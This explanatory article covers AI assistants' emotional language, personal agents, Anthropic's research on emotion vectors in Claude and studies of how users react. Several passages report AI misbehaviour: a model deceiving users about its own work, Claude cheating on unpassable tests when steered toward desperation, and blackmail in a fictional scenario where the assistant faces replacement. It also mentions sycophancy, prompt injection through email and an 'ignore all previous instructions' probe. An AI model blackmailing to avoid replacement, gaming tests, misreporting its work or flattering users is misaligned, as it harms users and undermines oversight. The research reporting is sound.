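# Emotional language and persuasion by AI assistants, and users' sense of being watched or steered

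## What today's AI assistants are and who can influence users through them

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known; Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. People use them for homework, coding and advice about illness, money and marriage. Their replies often contain emotional mimicry, which is language that people would read as expressing a feeling, whether or not the assistant has one. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure how these conversations affect people's beliefs and choices. The question is more pressing now that some assistants keep notes about their users, open their email and message them first, and some users feel that their assistant is watching or steering them.

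### From predicting text to playing a character

Each assistant runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers start with random values for the model's billions of numbers and an enormous collection of books, websites and forum posts. For each fragment in the collection, the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave it and adjusts the numbers so that *p* would have been a little higher. These adjustments are meant to reduce −log *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 1 in 2 and 4.6 when *p* is 1 in 100, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. After trillions of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, whether a recipe, a court judgment or a break-up letter. Continuing a break-up letter well requires some knowledge of how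 hurt people write, and researchers have found internal representations of emotions in these models.

At this stage the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations in which a helpful assistant replies. Then people, or other models following written guidelines, compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving each reply a score *r*. Usually, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of one point means 73%. The developer then has the language model write many replies and adjusts it towards the kind that score well.

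Training produces the assistant persona, the character a language model plays when it answers users. It is typically patient, polite and quick to offer more help. The ratings used in training are based on what raters liked when they read a response, and people do not always like what is true or good for them.

### What else goes into a reply

A model's only input is text, which the provider's software assembles into one long document before each reply. The model then continues that document. It usually opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user doesn't normally see. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a rented model might use the system prompt to give the assistant a name, forbid certain topics and tell it to mention certain accounts. Editing these instructions takes minutes and needs no new training, so an assistant's behaviour can change overnight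 without users being told.

Memory may come next, meaning facts from earlier conversations that the assistant stores and reuses. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this developed in ChatGPT. The April 2024 version saved short notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that picks out material from past chats without any request. The June 2026 version also revises its notes as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July.

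In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks ChatGPT for help with a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT avoids crowded food halls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating" and considers only hotels with strong air conditioning. The user mentioned neither preference in that conversation. Adapting replies to what the system knows or infers about a user is called personalisation. Here it produces clearly better travel advice than a generic reply would, but a user who had forgotten the earlier chats might wonder where the remark about seating came from. ChatGPT also uses some conclusions that the user never stated. OpenAI's example is that somebody who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions. Users can open a summary of the synthesised memories, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when, though the summary includes only highlights.

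Account access adds still more to the document. In October 2026, OpenAI let users connect iCloud mail and calendars and made its feature for linking bank accounts available to free-plan users in the United States, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Access also lets the model act by writing commands, such as one to send an email or fill in a form, which the provider's software executes.

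Unprompted messages also need a trigger, such as a timer or a new email. The software then assembles the document without any input from the user, and the model produces either a message or nothing. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, considers unprompted messages the feature that sets the new products apart from Siri and Alexa, which waited for a command. People who can ask for anything often cannot think what to ask for, and a suggestion gets them started and keeps them coming back. Siegler is enthusiastic about the products but adds that suggestions will seem "creepy" and drive people off if they draw too freely on the information the agent has. Some users of Muse and Instinct, two of the agents described below, have already complained.

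### The personal agents of 2026

A personal agent is an assistant that remembers its user, has access to accounts or devices, and can act or start a conversation without being asked.

Hobbyists were early users of AI agents. OpenClaw, created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers or on a cheap rented server. They connect it to their messaging apps, calendar, email and files, then largely leave it to work. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes the set-up of Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who was tired of throwing out forgotten groceries. One part scans barcodes and warns of expiry dates, another summarises the previous day's important Gmail, and a third vacuums chosen rooms. A text file, often named soul.md, sets out the agent's character, its values and what it must not do without asking.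 Users can therefore write much of what a commercial provider would put in a system prompt.

Google's Gemini Spark works in the background in Gmail, Docs and Sheets (Kanchwala, *Google Rolls Out Gemini Spark In India*). It is for paying subscribers. The July rollout covered the middle subscription tier in the United States and the top tier worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*).

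Muse, from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, has the best-documented audience. It reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays by card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. It has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and people talk to it in a separate app or, according to Meta (2026), in WhatsApp, where it appears among messages from friends. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can name it, give it a face and set how it communicates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and lets each person decide how much access it gets.

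Muse launched on 8 September 2026. About three weeks later, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people gave it at least one request a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The additional users presumably read what the agent offered without typing anything. By 23 October, Meta claimed over 10 million users. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million if both figures count the same group. Advertising helped Muse grow. The research firm Sensor Tower, cited in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in early October and that 30% of American users were still using it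 after seven days.

OpenAI's answer, Dots, followed on 29 September. Each dot runs a browser on its own cloud computer, and its user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots are fuzzy, colourful characters that users can name, and that they must get approval before taking sensitive actions. The journalist Casey Newton tried one called Kicker. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Kicker turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and did most of the work for an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. At the end of October, dots began texting some American subscribers updates that might be relevant to them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened the service to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide,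 and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can now also sign in to websites.

Instinct, a start-up about a year old, has gone furthest in doing without an app. The agent has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and users text it, ring it or forward it their mail. It can read verification codes and use bank cards, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report built around an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn. At the start of October it was still invitation-only, but user numbers were growing by 10 to 11% a day, which doubles them about every week. In *Instinct invite*, an admiring account, the Australian technology adviser Neely (2026) mentions a daily news brief, a managed inbox and warnings about the commute, and says some of the agent's unprompted suggestions "have genuinely caught me off guard."

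Far fewer people use agents than ordinary chat. OpenAI describes memory as serving hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, so evidence about ordinary conversation still applies to many more people than evidence about agents.

### Who or what can shape a message

Suppose an agent texts its user that their internet bill has gone up and offers to look for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists this among the things a dot will do. Such a text could have different causes, and the user cannot tell from the wording which of them led to it.

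The developer trained the model. By choosing the sample conversations and the guidelines for raters, it broadly decided how readily the persona offers help, and those choices affect everyone who uses the model. The provider, which may be a different company, runs the product and writes the system prompt, which might tell the agent to look for savings or to favour certain partner firms.

An advertiser or seller could pay for a place in the answer. Shinn told 虎嗅网 that agents funded by advertising would manipulate their users, and Instinct plans instead to take a commission from merchants, much as a credit card company does. Meta intends to fund Muse largely the same way and says that nothing people tell Muse reaches its advertising systems. A flat commission gives a company little reason to favor one airline over another, though the company still earns nothing if the user stays at home. Meta's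 launch picture, reproduced by The Next Web, includes the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A busy parent may welcome the reminder, but it is also a sales pitch. Both companies have an incentive to encourage purchases, but that is not evidence that either agent does so. OpenAI has less of this incentive because Dots come with a subscription.

An assistant can produce the same text from the user's own history, with no outside party involved. If the user complained about money in March and the assistant stored the remark, an offer in June to cut bills may simply reflect that complaint. The user may give the idea more weight the second time because it now looks like someone else's opinion.

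Finally, training gives assistants habits that nobody intended. For example, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Rules that make companies disclose paid placements or publish their system prompts would not address such habits, because a company cannot disclose a habit it has not noticed.

Strangers can also try to influence an agent that reads email, because anyone who can email the user can put text in front of the model, including text written to look like an instruction. Instinct therefore runs a separate security filter on incoming material.

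### ELIZA

Users also bring their own assumptions to these exchanges, and people attributed understanding to programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a template, so that "It seems that you hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark containing the word "my". The program had no representation of what the words meant. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording everybody's sessions, people objected that this would be spying on their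 most intimate thoughts. Weizenbaum told both stories in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and they are the first recorded case of people attributing understanding to a simple conversational program.

### How to read the experiments

Researchers run experiments to find out how large an effect is and whether the same people would have changed their minds anyway, because anecdotes like Weizenbaum's can't establish either. Most of these experiments share a design, which a made-up case can illustrate.

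Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign 500 to chat with an AI that argues for a new tram line. The other 500, the control group, chat with it about films. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start in age, politics and views on trams, so a later difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the conversation. If the control group had instead read a leaflet with the same arguments, the comparison would show only what conversation adds to a leaflet. Careful researchers also preregister the study, which means they publish their question and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot try many analyses and report only the most favorable one.

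Afterwards everyone rates the tram line from 0 to 100. The film group averages 50 and the tram group 54. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people's ratings differ to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD, which readers can compare with the result of a study that used a seven-point scale. This is a modest effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who talked about trams would be more favourable to the line about 56% of the time.

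A different sample of 1,000 people would produce a slightly different estimate, so researchers report a confidence interval. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Suppose the researchers also invite everyone to sign a petition for the tram, and 40% of the film group and 44% of the tram group sign. That is a difference of 4 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms, which is the figure a headline is more likely to use. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to +10 percentage points, which includes zero. The same study of 1,000 people can therefore show fairly clearly that a conversation shifted opinions but leave open whether it changed what anyone did.

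## How language models produce emotional language

Weizenbaum wrote the templates for all of ELIZA's replies himself, whereas today's assistants learn to produce condolences and congratulations through training. In 2026, researchers traced part of how a commercial model produces such language internally.

### Why a text predictor represents emotion

An angry customer and a satisfied one write different emails about the same refund, so a language model can predict the next words of either email better if its internal activity depends on the customer's mood. Training improves prediction, so it should produce this dependence without anyone designing it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation for the emotional language of Anthropic's Claude in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and add that a desperate character in a story also acts differently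 from a calm one. They expect models to represent hunger and tiredness for the same reason. However, assistants rarely talk as if they had a body.

Researchers call this first stage pretraining and call the later training that produces the assistant persona post-training. Developers can ask the model to be honest and helpful, but they can't write guidelines for every situation. In other situations, the model can still draw on what it learned from novels, advice columns and forums about how a kind, competent person answers. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison is limited because an actor also has feelings outside the role, and the study did not test whether the model has any.

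### Turning an emotion into a direction

A model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which a series of layers then revises. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If sad passages shift the point in a consistent direction, averaging over many passages should reveal that direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics for every word. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The topics were mostly everyday ones, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about nervousness had to convey it through sweaty palms or a hammering heart. The researchers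 then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. At any one layer, the calculation is:

*a*(*s*) = [*h*(*s*, 50) + *h*(*s*, 51) + … + *h*(*s*, *T*)] / (*T* − 49)

*u*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − [*m*(1) + *m*(2) + … + *m*(171)] / 171

*v*(*e*) = *u*(*e*) − Σₖ [*u*(*e*) · *p*ₖ] *p*ₖ

Here *h*(*s*, *t*) is the activation at token *t* of story *s*, and *T* is the number of tokens in the story. The average *a*(*s*) starts at the 50th token because the emotion may not be apparent before then. Averaging *a*(*s*) over the 1,200 stories for emotion *e* gives *m*(*e*). Subtracting the mean of *m*(*e*) over all 171 emotions gives *u*(*e*) and removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.

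Some of what remains may still be unrelated to emotion, so the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on in which these vary most. They kept enough directions to account for half of the variation. The product *u*(*e*) · *p*ₖ measures how far *u*(*e*) points along *p*ₖ, and the formula subtracts that part for each direction. The result, *v*(*e*), is the emotion vector.

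Suppose, for illustration, that each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, and that sad stories average (4, 7) while all stories average (1, 6). The difference is (3, 1). If neutral text varies mainly in the second number, then *p* is (0, 1). The dot product of the difference and *p* is 1, and subtracting (0, 1) from the difference leaves (3, 0) as the vector for "sad".

To measure "sad" in a new text, the researchers checked how closely the model's activation on that text pointed in the direction of the vector *v*(sad). This vector also directly raises the probability of the words "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

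### What the vectors respond to

A vector derived from stories might only detect a certain style of story, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on twelve messages of the kind users send, each implying an emotion without naming it. One user's daughter has taken her first steps, another has an eviction notice and no savings, and a third hears someone breaking into the flat while the phone battery runs out. The researchers measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vector for the implied emotion was generally strong for each message. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, including the break-in.

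The rise in "loving" seems to accompany the start of an assistant's turn more than any particular kind of news. Nearly all of these messages would move a sympathetic listener, but "loving" also rose between the end of the user's message and the colon in every case in another set of eight, which included a complaint about a dull sales report and a remark about 3,000-year-old honey.

Those eight messages also help separate the user's emotion from the assistant's. The researchers used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Vector readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings at the colon (0.11). Readings at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better than readings from the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59), so much of the reply's tone is already present before its first word.

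In another test, the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a variant, the user was delighted that the pain had gone and asked for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much stronger for the larger dose. Since the user in that message wasn't frightened, the vector can't simply be copying the user's mood.

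### Changing the model's choices

None of this shows that the vectors affect the model's behavior. To investigate, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

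The researchers then used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity to see how its output changes. They steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the shift closely followed how well each vector had predicted the model's choices before steering (a correlation of 0.85).

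This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the intervention was strong. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer. The researchers also asked the model to describe the activities under "blissful" steering. At a somewhat lower strength, the model called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At full strength, its description was no longer about fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from garbling the option rather than making it more attractive.

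### Warmth and sycophancy

The "loving" vector matters for persuasion because it is linked to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One test user believed that a dead grandfather was sending messages by flickering the lights. The vector was strongest where Claude wrote about the comfort the user was finding, and weaker where it explained that brains are good at spotting patterns.

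Steering showed that the link is causal. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting it made replies less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. Without steering, Claude politely suggested counting the paintings that had not come true. With "loving" added at a fifth of the strength used for the activities, it wrote of "extraordinary intuition" and told the user not to fear the gift. With "loving" subtracted, it made much the same sceptical points as it had without steering, but bluntly.

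A developer who makes an assistant warmer may therefore also make it more agreeable, unless further training separates the two. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the honest but warm disagreement of a trusted adviser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was seldom badly sycophantic without steering, so training can limit the tendency that the experiment showed.

Commercial models behave similarly. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares how strongly six of them endorsed users' premature decisions when the same facts were presented in a neutral or distressed tone. The average endorsement score was 27.9 with the neutral tone and 41.8 with the distressed one. The change was about 25 points for Google's Gemini Pro and not significant for Claude Opus. The experiment did not examine the models' internals, so a "loving" vector may not be the cause, but the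 differences between models suggest that developers have some control over the effect.

### What post-training changes

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the vectors to a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. Its readings correlated with those of the finished model at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones, so most of the emotional pattern existed before the model was trained as an assistant. Post-training consistently raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

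In one example, a user says they have stopped seeing friends and family because only the AI really listens. Representations of "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both the pretrained model and the finished assistant. The pretrained model began by saying it was honoured by the user's trust, and only then raised the isolation. The finished assistant opened with its concern and called the isolation a warning sign. This suggests that Claude's warmth comes largely from human writing, while its readiness to sound worried comes more from Anthropic's later training.

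The comparison depends on each vector meaning the same thing before and after post-training. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, tested something close to this in Google's openly available Gemma 2 models by deriving the vectors separately from three pretrained models and their assistant versions. Post-training barely changed how the vectors were arranged. It mainly changed when they became active and what the model then wrote.

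Other developers' models express emotion differently. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo and colleagues had one AI model provoke another for up to 20 turns, for instance by misunderstanding it repeatedly or changing the goal. A third model scored the emotion in the provoked model's replies. The researchers focused on distress in Google's models and reduced it with further training on preferred replies.

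Such training may change only the wording. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and steered it by adding or subtracting the "desperate" vector. Claude cheated in about 5% of attempts when they strongly subtracted the vector and about 70% when they strongly added it, yet some of the cheating transcripts read as composed. A calm tone is therefore weak evidence about a model's internal state, and the researchers warn that penalising emotional expression could teach a model to conceal the underlying states.

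### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude, like the sadness a person usually still feels hours after terrible news, and did not find one. The emotion vectors they studied represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a furious chef, the vectors represent the chef's anger, and they can return to representing the assistant's reactions when the story ends. The model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

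The researchers also trained a separate detector to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On dialogues like those used in training, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

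Claude can still sound consistently sad for a whole conversation, because the earlier messages remain in the text it continues. A mechanism called attention lets a language model's computation for each new token draw on any earlier one. A sad message can therefore affect every sentence of the reply without any mood persisting in between. The researchers do not rule out a lasting state that their methods would miss.

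### How a consoling reply arises

One of the twelve test messages begins "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and the user adds that they don't know what to do with all his things. The findings so far outline how an assistant produces a consoling answer.

When the model processes the message, the early layers mostly register the words themselves. "Things" is a neutral word, but by the later layers its activation also reflects the death and the fourteen years, and so represents the dog's things as a grieving person's keepsakes. At the last token before the reply, the representations of "sad" and "loving" are both active.

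These two vectors help set the probabilities of the first words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply could open only with a condolence or a list of animal charities that accept used beds, and that the two openings had equal scores. Each would have a 50% chance. If the vectors add 2 points to the condolence's score, its chance rises to 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. Post-training has probably raised that chance further, assuming that raters preferred replies that acknowledged a loss before giving advice.

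The software picks a word, adds it to the document and runs the model again. Once the reply begins "I'm so sorry", a gentle second sentence is far more likely than a brisk one, because people who open that way usually stay gentle. The model may then say that there is no hurry to decide what to do with the dog's lead and bowl. If the user's next message asks for help with a spreadsheet, the sad tone may fade within a few words, but the document still mentions the dog, so the model may bring him up again when saying goodbye.

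If a personal agent stores a note that a user's dog died, it could even send a kind message on the anniversary. That line of text would be the only thing that had lasted through the year. How such messages affect people and whether they deceive anyone are separate questions.

### Replication in open models

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's internal numbers, so outsiders can only repeat the study on models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the procedure most closely, using 205,200 new stories and the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B. The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. A second axis correlated with ratings of arousal, or intensity, at 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma.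 But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the match in Gemma appeared only in later layers and only with the full set of emotions.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence in two smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal depended on who had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories by one model and no more than 0.21 with stories by the other.

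The valence result is solid, but it is the least surprising part of the original study. Hollowell found that the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already almost parallel in Gemma's table of word meanings, before any layer had processed them. A model could have this arrangement without using it.

Evidence that the vectors influence open models is weaker. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and asked the models to sort tweets into positive and negative. Accuracy fell 2.4 percentage points more in one model and 1.1 more in the other than when the researchers removed random directions that disturbed the models' activity equally. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were smaller and none was statistically reliable. The directions may carry information about positive and negative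 tone rather than anything specifically emotional.

*Gemotions*, an informal project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated an Anthropic experiment in which an assistant at a fictional company learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In Anthropic's experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered towards "desperate" and none when steered towards "calm". For a compressed version of Gemma 4, *Gemotions* reported rates of 86% without steering, 89% when steered towards "desperate", 82% when steered towards "calm" and 91% when steered away from "calm". With 100 runs per condition, the widest gap, 9 points, has a 95% interval of about 0 to 18 points. The rates moved in the expected direction, but chance could almost account for the differences. The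 evidence for large effects on behaviour therefore still comes mainly from one company's study of its own model.

### Whether these are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for the patterns they found of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations. They do not claim that the model feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "functional". They ask whether the representations perform the two main functions of emotions in living beings, which are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the mind deals with it. They do not insist on a body or conscious feeling.

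They credit Claude with some interpretation, since its vectors respond to context. But brain-imaging studies have not found one reliable signature for each emotion. Fear looks different across people and occasions, so a single consistent "afraid" vector seems to them more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear.

This criticism is less damaging than it sounds. Averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, so the method cannot show that Claude's signatures are uniform. The two sides also largely agree about what the vectors are, since Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as representations of emotion concepts.

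Anthropic's term is harder to defend on reorganisation, the way an emotion changes how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares their bodies to act, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure and an emotion vector influences the output like any other piece of context. They would change their minds if emotion-like representations produced sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kind of response.

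Steering Claude with "desperate" made it cheat and blackmail more, which goes well beyond choosing sadder words. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) separates what an emotion feels like from the causal role it plays, and argues that a pattern with no effects would not count as an emotion in the causal sense. The steering results show that the "desperate" pattern in Claude does have effects.

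Although a model's structure is fixed, its attention can vary more than the objection suggests, because the model recalculates for every token how much weight to give each earlier token. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, while writing a reply, gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. This falls well short of showing an effect like fear narrowing a person's attention. Emotional words may draw attention simply because they are informative, and the measurement doesn't show that an emotion representation caused the shift.

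Sofroniew and colleagues found no state that persists, which supports the critics on duration, but they reply that a system able to look back at every earlier word may not need one. A direct test would be to add the "afraid" vector for only one sentence, then measure whether the model still gives more weight to signs of danger several paragraphs later.

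## What emotional language does to the people who read it

An assistant's condolences can affect a reader whether or not the model has anything like an emotion. Someone whose dog has died may rate a reply as kind, feel understood, and still be just as lonely a month later. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

Emotional language from AI assistants could affect many people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that, over the previous year, a third had turned to AI for emotional support, company or socialising, and about 4% did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used companionship apps.

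### Passing for a person

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Judges chatted with both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine as the person half the time.

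Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, in 73% of 254 games. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the instructions only told them to convince the judge they were human, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked GPT-4o, which also had the shorter instructions, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA at 23%. Success therefore depended heavily on the character, which was quite unlike ChatGPT's usual polite persona.

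Moving language is poor evidence that a person wrote a text. In half of the games, judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this.

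Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version of the Turing test, using GPT-5 and Llama because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Models passed at that length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Machines were easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time overall and 84% of the time when one of the speakers was a machine.

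A more recent paper, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a language model could pass for a particular person. The model had access to ten years of one author's private messages, and the author's friends and colleagues served as judges. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the model over a friend who was also imitating the author. They chose the real author over the model in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing, which would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. The experiment does show that a message archive of the kind some personal agents can read is enough to attempt such an imitation.

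### What a label changes

Users of an assistant normally know they are talking to a machine, so the Turing test is a poor guide to how they react. Studies of empathy have compared how people react to replies when they know a machine wrote them and when they don't.

People tend to rate AI replies above human ones when they don't know the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an early comparison of answers to medical questions from an internet forum. Health professionals preferred the AI's answer to a doctor's in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found it more empathetic. Doctors answering strangers online are an easy standard to beat. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used a harder one, including replies from trained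 crisis responders, and raters still judged the AI more compassionate. But these raters were onlookers, and a person in trouble might react differently.

In a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, then rated a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but they rated any reply lower when they believed an AI had written it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that the two sources scored about equally when the labels were truthful. This is the fairest comparison for ordinary use, because ChatGPT's users always know the source.

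People rate medical advice as slightly less empathetic when they are told an AI was involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated advice that the researchers attributed to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Empathy ratings were 0.27 SD lower for the AI than for the human, and 0.26 SD lower for the human working with an AI, so adding a person to the label didn't help. People found the advice equally easy to understand whatever the label said.

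In Wenger and colleagues' first study, 152 adults imagined distressing events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, they chose whether to draw a consoling reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate, and research assistants had written the human replies and GPT-4o the others. Later studies used better human replies and participants' own experiences. People chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI's replies higher for quality and for making them feel heard, and thought more effort had gone into them.

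One weakness of the ratings is that people rated only the replies they had chosen. Those who often picked the AI deck may have been inclined to like its replies. The preference for humans doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that people want more than good wording from a consoling message.

### A month with a friendly assistant

Even a truthful rating of a single reply can't show what happens when conversations continue. Kirk and colleagues studied this with activation steering, the technique that Anthropic's researchers used on Claude. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking in a version of Llama 3.1. This behaviour includes simulated emotion, humour, personal disclosures about itself and signs of personal interest in the user. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to control its strength. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, at +1 it actively seeks a relationship, and at −1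 it is cold and formal.

The 2,028 adults in the main trial each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (personal matters or politics), and whether the model could draw on earlier chats were assigned at random. The results below compare versions with λ above zero to versions with λ below zero, on scales from 0 to 100.

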